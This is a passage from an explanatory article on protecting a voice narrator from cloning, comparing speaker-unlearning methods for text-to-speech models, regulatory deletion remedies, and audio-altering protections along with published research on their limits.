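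This reduced similarity to the ten speakers to 0.169, near the upper end of the usual range for strangers. The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the original training data. Clones of other people were only slightly worse, even when their real voices resembled one of the ten.

The main drawback was the further training, which took 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model. Similarity to the forgotten speakers fell within the first tenth of this further training, but the model also became worse at imitating everyone else, and much of the remaining training was needed to repair that damage.

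*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports much less success with the same method on F5-TTS, where it took 430 hours, or about 18 days, on two graphics processors. The paper proposes TruS, which needs no retraining. When someone requests the voice of a person who has opted out, TruS compares the model's internal signals for that voice with the average for 30 other speakers, and subtracts much of the difference as the model generates speech.

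| Model and method | Similarity to opted-out speakers (lower is better) | Similarity to other speakers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| VoiceBox, retrained without the speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| VoiceBox, teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| F5-TTS, original | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| F5-TTS, teacher-guided unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| F5-TTS, TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 |

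TruS also works on people outside the training data, reducing the similarity between the clone and the real speaker from 0.668 to 0.488, although word errors rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. Those clones would still sound much more like the real speaker than a stranger does. In practice, TruS is closer to a list of blocked voices than to deletion, because it has to keep an embedding of everyone who opts out so that it can recognise them. Nora would have to leave her voiceprint with the company to stop it from using her voice.

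Someone with a copy of the model may also be able to reverse the unlearning. Kim and colleagues restored the forgotten voices by training on 15 minutes of audio per speaker, though one minute was not enough and the restored model imitated other people badly. Nora's audiobook would supply eleven hours of audio, so unlearning would protect her better if the model stayed on a company's servers than if anyone could download it.

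Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. That remedy suits a model built around one person, but it would be excessive to destroy a general model because one of thousands of narrators withdraws consent. A contract should require the company to delete that narrator's clone, block new ones and exclude the narrator's recordings from the next version of the general model.

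### Recordings altered to resist cloning

DeFake, one of the winners of the FTC's contest, distorts a recording to make the voice harder to clone. AntiFake, an earlier tool from Ning Zhang's group, tries to make the resulting clone sound like somebody else. Its developers reported in 2023 that it protected more than 95% of samples against five cloning systems. SafeSpeech, published in 2025, also aims to make recordings unsuitable for fine-tuning a model.

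Later tests have been less encouraging. *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports that existing clean-up methods could remove much of the protection from altered speech, although some distortion still made the clones worse. The researchers then developed a method that removed more. The protection may still stop a casual user who uploads a clip without cleaning it, but it is unlikely to stop someone determined to clone a particular person.

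Even a small loss of sound quality could matter to Nora because publishers pay her for clean recordings. The protection may suit a short public video better than an audiobook. People who want to defeat it can also keep improving their software for as long as the recording is available.
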